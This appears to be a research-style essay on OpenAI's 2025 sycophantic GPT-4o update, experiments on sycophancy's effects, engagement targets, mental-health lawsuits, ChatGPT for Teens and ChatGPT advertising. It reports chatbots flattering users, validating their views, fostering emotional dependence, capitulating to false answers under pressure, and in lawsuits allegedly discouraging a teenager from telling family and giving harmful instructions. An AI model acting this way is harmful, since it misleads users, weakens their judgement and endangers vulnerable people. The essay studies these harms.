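In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also promised a choice of personalities and more chances for users to try models before release. Willison called the post relatively thin. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than short-term feedback, but people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that misleads them.

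The commitments of 2 May were more specific. OpenAI would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of qualitative evidence alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. OpenAI also promised to:

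- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, let volunteers try an early version before release
- announce even small updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important promise, that a tester's objection could stop a launch, is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because the public would never see the blocked model. Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI announces its updates.

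### Whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots

The view that OpenAI put growth first assumes that sycophancy is good for growth. Several experiments have since tested parts of that assumption.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control and immigration with chatbots. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, and chose to interact with them, over disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the researchers separated validation from one-sided facts and found that validation accounted for people's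 enjoyment, while the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. The sycophantic responses also made them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, their sense of being right was about 25% higher than in the comparison group, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower.

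These results fit what OpenAI's employees described, since the same behaviour raised approval and left users with worse judgement. But the comparison favours sycophancy, because most people would rather hear agreement than disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by including a chatbot that offered neither. In the study, 500 people talked briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% under an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

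The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions. Those who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, but a brief A/B test would miss this kind of harm. The trial offers little evidence about retention, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people a bonus for completing them. Dropout did not differ significantly between the kinds of AI.

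HH replaced a model that was already sycophantic, so the most relevant comparison is between mild and strong sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made that comparison with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with it, and in another, 198 used it for feedback on emails they had written.

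In the policy discussions, participants rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on satisfaction, respect or trust, and people did not exchange significantly more messages with them. This may be because the ordinary version was already agreeable, matching users' stated views in 72 to 80% of cases on three standard tests. But the study had only about 50 people for each version, so it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point, which a company testing on a large number of users might detect.

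The experiments show fairly convincingly that people approve less of a chatbot that challenges them. It is much less clear whether HH's additional flattery brought people back, because none of the experiments measured whether people returned voluntarily over days or weeks, and HH also differed from GG in other ways, including its use of memory and more recent data. Some of the increase in daily returns may have come from real improvements. This matters for judging the launch because OpenAI's managers could have seen the increase and honestly believed they had a better product.

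### Error, growth or weak review

Lambert argues that the update was an honest measurement mistake. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and that almost all of them looked good. Researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches, and these measurements left out what mattered. Lambert acknowledges that many respected people in AI thought OpenAI made the change deliberately and reversed it only because of the reaction. He disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about user retention at all.

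This is a persuasive account of the training. A company that wanted to make its product subtly addictive would not have chosen flattery so crude that users mocked it within hours. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, also said after the rollback that the behaviour was unintentional, and that team had reason to be critical. The account explains the launch less well, because Lambert spoke to people who train models, and product managers also help decide whether to release them. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for Turley's product team.

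The case that growth overrode judgement is that OpenAI followed user data favouring HH despite its experts' doubts. Delaying the release would probably have done little harm, since GG was already available and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper mentions a deadline. A few more days would have given staff time to turn a vague concern into a simple test. On the other hand, a routine update offered only a modest commercial gain, and the user data included people's stated preferences as well as their visits. Someone who cared only about helping users could have given those preferences a lot of weight.

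OpenAI itself largely blamed a weak review process, and this explanation has the firmest evidence because it rests on the company's own admissions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, writing that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was failing to meet the company's goals. OpenAI had little excuse for not having a sycophancy test, since its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

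But a test might not have been enough. In Naveed and Fain's results, the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users at almost the same rate, about 94%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, however, the mild version ended with 45% of its answers correct and the strong one with 9%, so a company that measured only validation would have missed most of the difference. Adler raised a related worry with Goldman, that training a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy.

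The weak review is also partly evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI spent about two years paying for detailed measurements of how often people used ChatGPT before it required any test of whether the chatbot was flattering them. Usage is far easier to measure than sycophancy, which explains some of the delay. But if OpenAI had regarded flattery as a serious threat to its mission, it would probably have built at least a rough test in that time, especially after prohibiting flattery in its own rules.

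All three explanations therefore seem partly right. An error in training produced the flattery, the review process had no reliable way to detect it, and when experts noticed something, OpenAI gave more weight to signs that users liked the product. How much this last step reveals about OpenAI's priorities depends on what the decision-makers had heard. As a rough judgement, a commercial-first company might have launched HH with probability 0.7. A mission-first company that knew only that some testers found the model slightly off might have done so with probability 0.4, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If its leaders had known that their own specialists were calling the model sycophantic, 0.2 seems more realistic, and the ratio rises to 3.5. OpenAI's published account supports the lower ratio, while the unnamed employees' account points towards the higher one.

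### What the quick rollback shows

OpenAI decided to withdraw HH about two days after finishing the release, although the model had won its A/B test. In its second public explanation, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it trains and tests its models and admitted that it had overruled its testers. Willison compared this explanation to a good engineering report on a service outage. A company concerned only with its image could have stopped at the first explanation, so this candour counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour.

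The withdrawal itself is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities. By Sunday the flattery had become a public joke, and Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. A company would have wanted to end that whether it put commercial goals or its mission first. OpenAI also may not have given up any growth, because an increase in daily visits measured during a quiet trial might not have lasted once the ridicule began.

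OpenAI's response to sycophancy that drew less ridicule is a better test of its priorities. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, remarked at the time that the uproar came from GPT-4o being "really, really bad at being a sycophant". The previous version was better at it, in that it had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry. OpenAI removed the version that embarrassed it and restored the previous one, which its chief executive had also called too sycophantic. The previous version's gains in mathematics and coding were a reasonable justification for restoring it, but OpenAI still accepted a known risk to some users in order to keep a more capable product.

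## Returning users as a measure of success after the rollback

After withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions. In August 2025 it said publicly that it judged ChatGPT's success partly by whether people came back, and in October it told its staff to increase the number of daily users. By then its own research had linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence.

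### The August statement and Code Orange

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI wrote that instead of "measuring success by time spent or clicks," it cared more about whether people had done what they came for. It added that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But OpenAI still tracked retention, the share of users who come back within a set period such as a day, week or month, and took their return as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

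OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and keep subscribing. In the same statement, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare but clearly knew that some regular users were not doing well.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with several goals, including a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of 2025.

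This goal is consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI kept return visits as one of its two measures, but it adds a numerical target and a deadline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report the memo's other goals, so the memo may also have set limits on unhealthy use. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as helping users "thrive and reach their goals".

A mission-first company facing a strong competitor might also set a growth target, because a chatbot can't benefit people who abandon it. The memo is informative because Turley linked the product's weaker appeal to its safer version. As a rough estimate, a commercial-first company would set such a goal in these circumstances with probability 0.9 and a mission-first company with probability 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The ratio would be higher if the memo included a request to undo some of the safety work,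 and lower if it included a limit on dependence.

### Shorter visits and more daily use

OpenAI could reduce the time people spend on each visit to ChatGPT and still increase the number of people who use it each day. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might have 1,000 account holders, 400 of whom use it on a typical day.

| | Starting point | Shorter visits | Shorter but more frequent visits |
|---|---|---|---|
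| People using it that day | 400 | 420 | 420 |
| Visits per person | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minutes per visit | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Total minutes | 6,000 | 5,040 | 8,400 |

In both new situations, daily active users rise by 5% and each visit gets shorter. Total time falls by 16% if people still visit once a day, but rises by 40% if they visit twice. OpenAI later promised, when it introduced advertising, not to optimise for time spent. Under that promise, it could still pursue either result by trying to increase daily use.

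The same 5% increase can also come from different groups of people. If each of the 1,000 account holders uses the chatbot on 12 days out of 30, an average of 400 use it each day. The company could reach 420 by attracting 50 new people with the same habits. It could also reach 420 if 100 existing users went from 12 days a month to 18 while the other 900 changed nothing. The daily total would be the same whether those 100 people had found a good use for the chatbot at work or had become dependent on it.

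### Why people come back

Return visits are probably a better measure of success than time spent. A chatbot can prolong a conversation with needless questions, but people have little reason to return to a tool that wastes their time. For a programmer or a student, daily use may be a sign that the product is useful.

But someone who talks to ChatGPT instead of seeing friends will also return every day. Retention can even fall because ChatGPT helped someone, for example if it persuades a lonely person to call a relative and that person then needs the chatbot less. To tell usefulness from attachment, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as whether people feel distressed without the chatbot, see less of their friends or wish they used it less.

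OpenAI's staff had known about the problem since 2020, when they examined Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology. Some Replika users said they needed their chatbot companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

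### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI began its first research on users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, with the MIT Media Lab. The two teams had results by March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. Nobody read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of its other users. They also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users.

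The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The conversations varied much more. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed hardly any sign of most cues, but a small number showed a given cue in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would largely hide this small group.

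The survey relied on volunteers, who may not be typical. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not tell whether a person's emotional use grew because of the model's behavior or events in that person's life.

To learn more about cause and effect, the teams ran a trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

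People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores on the same measures. Most participants were far from severe dependence, however. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

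The trial does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic but not the time people spent. Someone going through a breakup, for example, might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and about 61% of recruits did not finish. Participants had to return every day, so the trial offers no evidence about why people return by choice.

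People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 42% more than the text group's 4.35 minutes, but they reported less dependence for a given amount of use. This complicates the view that a more engaging product is more harmful. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the voice itself affected how long people talked, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

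This evidence was too weak to justify discouraging frequent use, but it was a good reason to check further before treating frequent use as a sign of success. OpenAI was well placed to run a better trial. For instance, it could have randomly given some volunteers a daily limit and measured their loneliness later. Phang and colleagues thought users should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which would rule out a hidden A/B test but allow a trial with volunteers.

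### How many users showed signs of trouble

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, so those rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

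The estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT. The estimates also describe users after OpenAI had introduced a safer model, so the rates under GPT-4o may have been higher. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. But most people who are prone to it would show no signs in a sample of chats.

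Turley's team could not have met Code Orange's goal of a 5% increase in daily users through strong attachment alone. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, and even 5% of 200 million is 10 million, about eight times the estimated number of strongly attached users. A more realistic worry is that changes meant to make ChatGPT more appealing to everyone would deepen a small group's attachment as a side effect.

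### The Raine case and later lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began discussing suicide with it in March 2025. According to the newspaper, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before he died in April.

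His parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025. OpenAI denied their allegations, as *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reported that December, but it acknowledged after the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Heavy use is therefore a safety problem regardless of its effect on loneliness, because the people who talked to ChatGPT longest could have had the weakest protection.

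OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and many more cases have followed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four complaints on 14 October 2026, one of which alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The group and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, and California courts now handle many of those together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. In a separate case, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

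Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, which, if true, would mean that OpenAI intended users to become attached.

Not every case is about attachment. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege in a suit filed in late October that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

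The lawsuits are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives so far, because a complaint presents one side and lawyers choose the most serious cases. Internal documents would be much stronger evidence, especially any showing what ChatGPT's teams had to maximise and whether anyone proposed a limit. The known evidence of that kind, including the Code Orange memo, came from employees who spoke to journalists.

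### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

Days after the August statement, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Of the problems tested, addiction is the most likely to increase return visits.

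Many users disliked the change, and some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers within days. There was a humane argument for this, since an abrupt withdrawal can hurt people who are already attached. But OpenAI had just acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with delusion and dependency, and it could have announced a gradual withdrawal instead.

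OpenAI did add some protection. In September it introduced a system that detects emotionally sensitive conversations and switches them midway to GPT-5-thinking, the model it considered best for high-stakes situations (*OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*). On 3 October it updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80% (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The company also created a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It had not required such a test before releasing the April update.

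Code Orange came in the same month as this safety work. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and in the same post he announced the plan for sexual content. Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A friendly tone doesn't have to involve flattery, and adults differ in what they like, but the people most at risk of becoming attached to ChatGPT may be the most likely to choose the warmest personality.

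On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)* (2026) describes the distress of people who relied on it for emotional advice. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, said that newer models had more guardrails against "bad attachments". She had told Wired in November that mental health was one of her first initiatives at OpenAI, and that Meta, her former employer, had not anticipated the risks of its products well (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*).

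### ChatGPT for Teens

In December 2025 OpenAI promised to put teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals", one of its few public statements to rank its aims so plainly. The main product by which to judge that promise is ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, a set of default protections for people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises break reminders and says that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can block use at set times and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

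Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and published the results in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Part of the test used 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a crisis resource:

| Share of responses that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
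| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Ended on a question | 28% | 2% |

Many of the lost closing questions were checks on whether the teenager was safe, so the fall may not be an improvement, even though closing questions are an easy way to prolong a conversation. ChatGPT also still ended crisis responses with offers of further help, and told one tester with symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

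The testers found little change in how ChatGPT handled attachment. When one tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

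Break reminders were also rare. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats could go all evening without one.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference in the results. The institute also did not calculate how closely its raters agreed. The new rating makes the decline look sharper than it was. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, and a month later it separately rated ChatGPT's use for mental health support "Unacceptable Risk". The 2026 assessment combines the two.

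OpenAI's own tests are narrower in scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that August's model update, was the first to include tests specifically for users under 18. The tests used difficult cases on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, and found no statistically significant difference from earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, also has an under-18 section. OpenAI warns against reading the scores as rates of harm in ordinary use, because it builds the tests from hard cases. It did not list emotional dependence among the subjects of the August under-18 tests, although it tests emotional reliance separately for users in general.

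The August report also describes a decision like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the stronger of the two new models did significantly worse than its predecessor. OpenAI released it anyway, because its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI did improve on the April decision by using the experiments to measure harmful responses rather than how much users liked the model, and by disclosing the conflicting results on the day of the release.

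The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues more harshly, in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, that the teen version proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chooses not to. This goes too far, because OpenAI already has rules against unhealthy emotional dependence for adults and applies stricter ones to teenagers. Adults also have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. Still, OpenAI could make the stricter settings the default for everyone and let adults turn them off, which would protect people who never think to look for them.

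### Which choices cost OpenAI usage

OpenAI knows far more than outsiders about how each change affected use, so these effects are partly guesses:

| Choice | Likely effect on daily use | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPT-5 less validating | Lower, judging by Turley's message | Criticism of GPT-4o |
| Restoring GPT-4o | Higher | Distress at its sudden removal |
| Break reminders | Very small | Criticism of long sessions |
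| Selectable personalities | Higher | Differences in taste |
| Retiring GPT-4o | Slightly lower | Lawsuits, and the cost of running an old model |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Slightly lower, if the limits work | Lawsuits and pressure from parents |
| Unlimited free text chats, from August 2026 | Higher | Wider access to AI |

OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5 as the default is the best evidence that it made a real sacrifice. Users complained, a competitor was gaining and the head of ChatGPT thought the safer version wasn't connecting, but OpenAI did not bring back GPT-4o for everyone. A mission-first company might have made the same decision with probability 0.8, and a commercial-first company with probability 0.5, since it would also fear lawsuits and want to promote its newest model. The ratio of the commercial-first probability to the mission-first one is about 0.6, which roughly cancels the ratio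 of 1.8 for the Code Orange goal.

Retiring GPT-4o also took away a model that some paying customers were devoted to. But it had stopped being the default six months earlier, so the loss in usage was probably small compared with ChatGPT's total, and OpenAI no longer had to run a model that featured in lawsuits against it.

Break reminders do the least harm to the measure that OpenAI kept, which is whether users return. The original pop-up asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who takes a break and comes back the next morning spends less time in ChatGPT but still counts as a daily user on both days.

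## Advertising in ChatGPT

Since February 2026, a free user's return to ChatGPT has given OpenAI a chance to show an advertisement, as well as adding to its count of daily users. OpenAI describes its ads as a way to give more people access to AI. Altman had said for years that he disliked advertising.

### Altman's change of mind

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had no advertising-based business model and was not trying to build profiles of its users. He added that the company would love people to use ChatGPT less, because it was short of chips. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never" (Rappler, 2023).

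Sam Altman made his best-known remarks on advertising at Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024, as Harvard Magazine (2024) reported. He said that he hated ads and that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". According to DT Next's *For whose sake*, he found the idea of mixing ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". He also called advertising a "last resort".

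Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* traces how Altman's position on advertising softened during 2025. In March he said he would rather charge a commission of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found with Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. By the middle of the year he was "not totally against" ads, although he felt Google Search had got worse. Later he praised Instagram's ads for leading him to products he would never have found, and said OpenAI could probably design ads that were "a net win to the user". By then OpenAI was hiring people to build an advertising platform, and in an internal document it forecast $1 billion of new revenue in 2026 from "free user monetization".

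Altman never ruled ads out, so launching them broke no promise. But he had called them a last resort, yet in January 2026 OpenAI called its subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong". Either Altman had come to think better of ads, as his comments about Instagram suggest, or OpenAI wanted more money than those businesses could bring in, or both. OpenAI's spending plans make the need for money easy to believe.

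OpenAI paused all development of advertising under Altman's internal "code red" directive of 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI announced its advertising plans 45 days later, so the pause probably cost the company little revenue.

### The five principles

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers. It set out five principles:

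| Principle | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports the mission and makes AI more accessible |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate from them and clearly labelled |
| Conversation privacy | OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and will always have a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier |
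| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue |

OpenAI also said in the announcement that only logged-in adults would see ads, which would appear at the bottom of answers and relate to the current conversation. It would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI presented these as features of a first test, not permanent commitments, and has since changed several of them.

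### Expansion during 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. According to PPC Land, it charged advertisers $60 per thousand views and required them to commit at least $200,000. By late March the test had more than 600 advertisers and annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $100 million, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said OpenAI had "banked" $100 million in six weeks, but six weeks of revenue at that rate is about $12 million.

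In May OpenAI let American businesses buy ads themselves through an online tool, and began charging by the click as well as by the view. It extended advertising to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and in late August to 31 European countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after its launch.

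By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total as 83, but it also reported 63 countries in September, and 26 more makes 89. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported deals with the two advertising technology companies to fill ad space that OpenAI had not sold.

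In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT's annualized advertising run rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether that pace will continue after the holidays.

OpenAI's actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. If the run rate grew steadily between the announced figures and stays between $2 billion and $3 billion in December, the total from less than eleven months of selling ads would be roughly $700 million to $900 million. That would be a little less than the $1 billion in the internal document.

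### How ChatGPT selects an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to look up ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
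3. Other checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to attract engagement. Filters apply advertisers' targeting and budgets, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. The language model does not set the price.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise ChatGPT shows it below the answer, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

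Advertisers can influence the matching with "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be useful. According to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, these hints do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. The matching also uses the text of the ad, the web page it links to and, for users who have personalisation switched on, information from their wider use of ChatGPT.

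OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It has not published the exact formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose that two advertisers, A and B, compete for one place:

| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price it will pay for a click | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Relevance | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score (bid × relevance) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
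| Bid it would need to match its rival's score | $6.75 | $2.22 |

B wins despite its lower bid because its ad is much more relevant. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the minimum bid it needed to match the runner-up, so B pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or $2.22. B would have paid the same if it had bid $4, so bidders have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them.

Weighting by relevance can raise revenue as well as help users. Suppose the relevance score is the chance that a user clicks. (Real chances are far lower, but only the ratio between them matters here.) Each time OpenAI shows B's ad, it earns 0.9 × $2.22, or $2.00 on average. If it ignored relevance and sold the place to A at B's bid of $3, it would earn 0.4 × $3, or $1.20. OpenAI says the auction aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, and one ad will often do both. The two goals conflict when the ad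 people are most likely to click is bad for them, such as an expensive loan offered to someone worried about debt.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promises

OpenAI has built answer independence into its software by keeping the ad system's services, models and code separate from those that write answers. A fault in the ad system therefore doesn't delay a reply, and an advertiser's bid is unlikely to alter a particular answer. Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetisation, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model". Outsiders could partly check this claim by putting the same questions to many free accounts, half with ads and half without, and comparing how often each group's answers recommend advertisers' products.

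Newer ad formats keep ads separate from answers but make them harder to ignore. On 5 October OpenAI announced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is creating an image. Keys (2026), in *ChatGPT to begin displaying image-based ad spots*, reported that the ads would be prominently labelled and kept separate from the user's picture. Someone waiting for a picture has little else to look at, whereas someone who sees an ad below an answer can read the answer instead. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described image generation as the starting point for ads during processing time, so OpenAI could later show them while users wait for other tasks.

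Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, go further by giving advertising the same conversational form as ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that after clicking an ad, the user can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The business presumably shapes what the agent says, since it is paying for that. OpenAI's promise of answer independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, so Sponsored Agents do not break it as long as users understand whose agent they are talking to.

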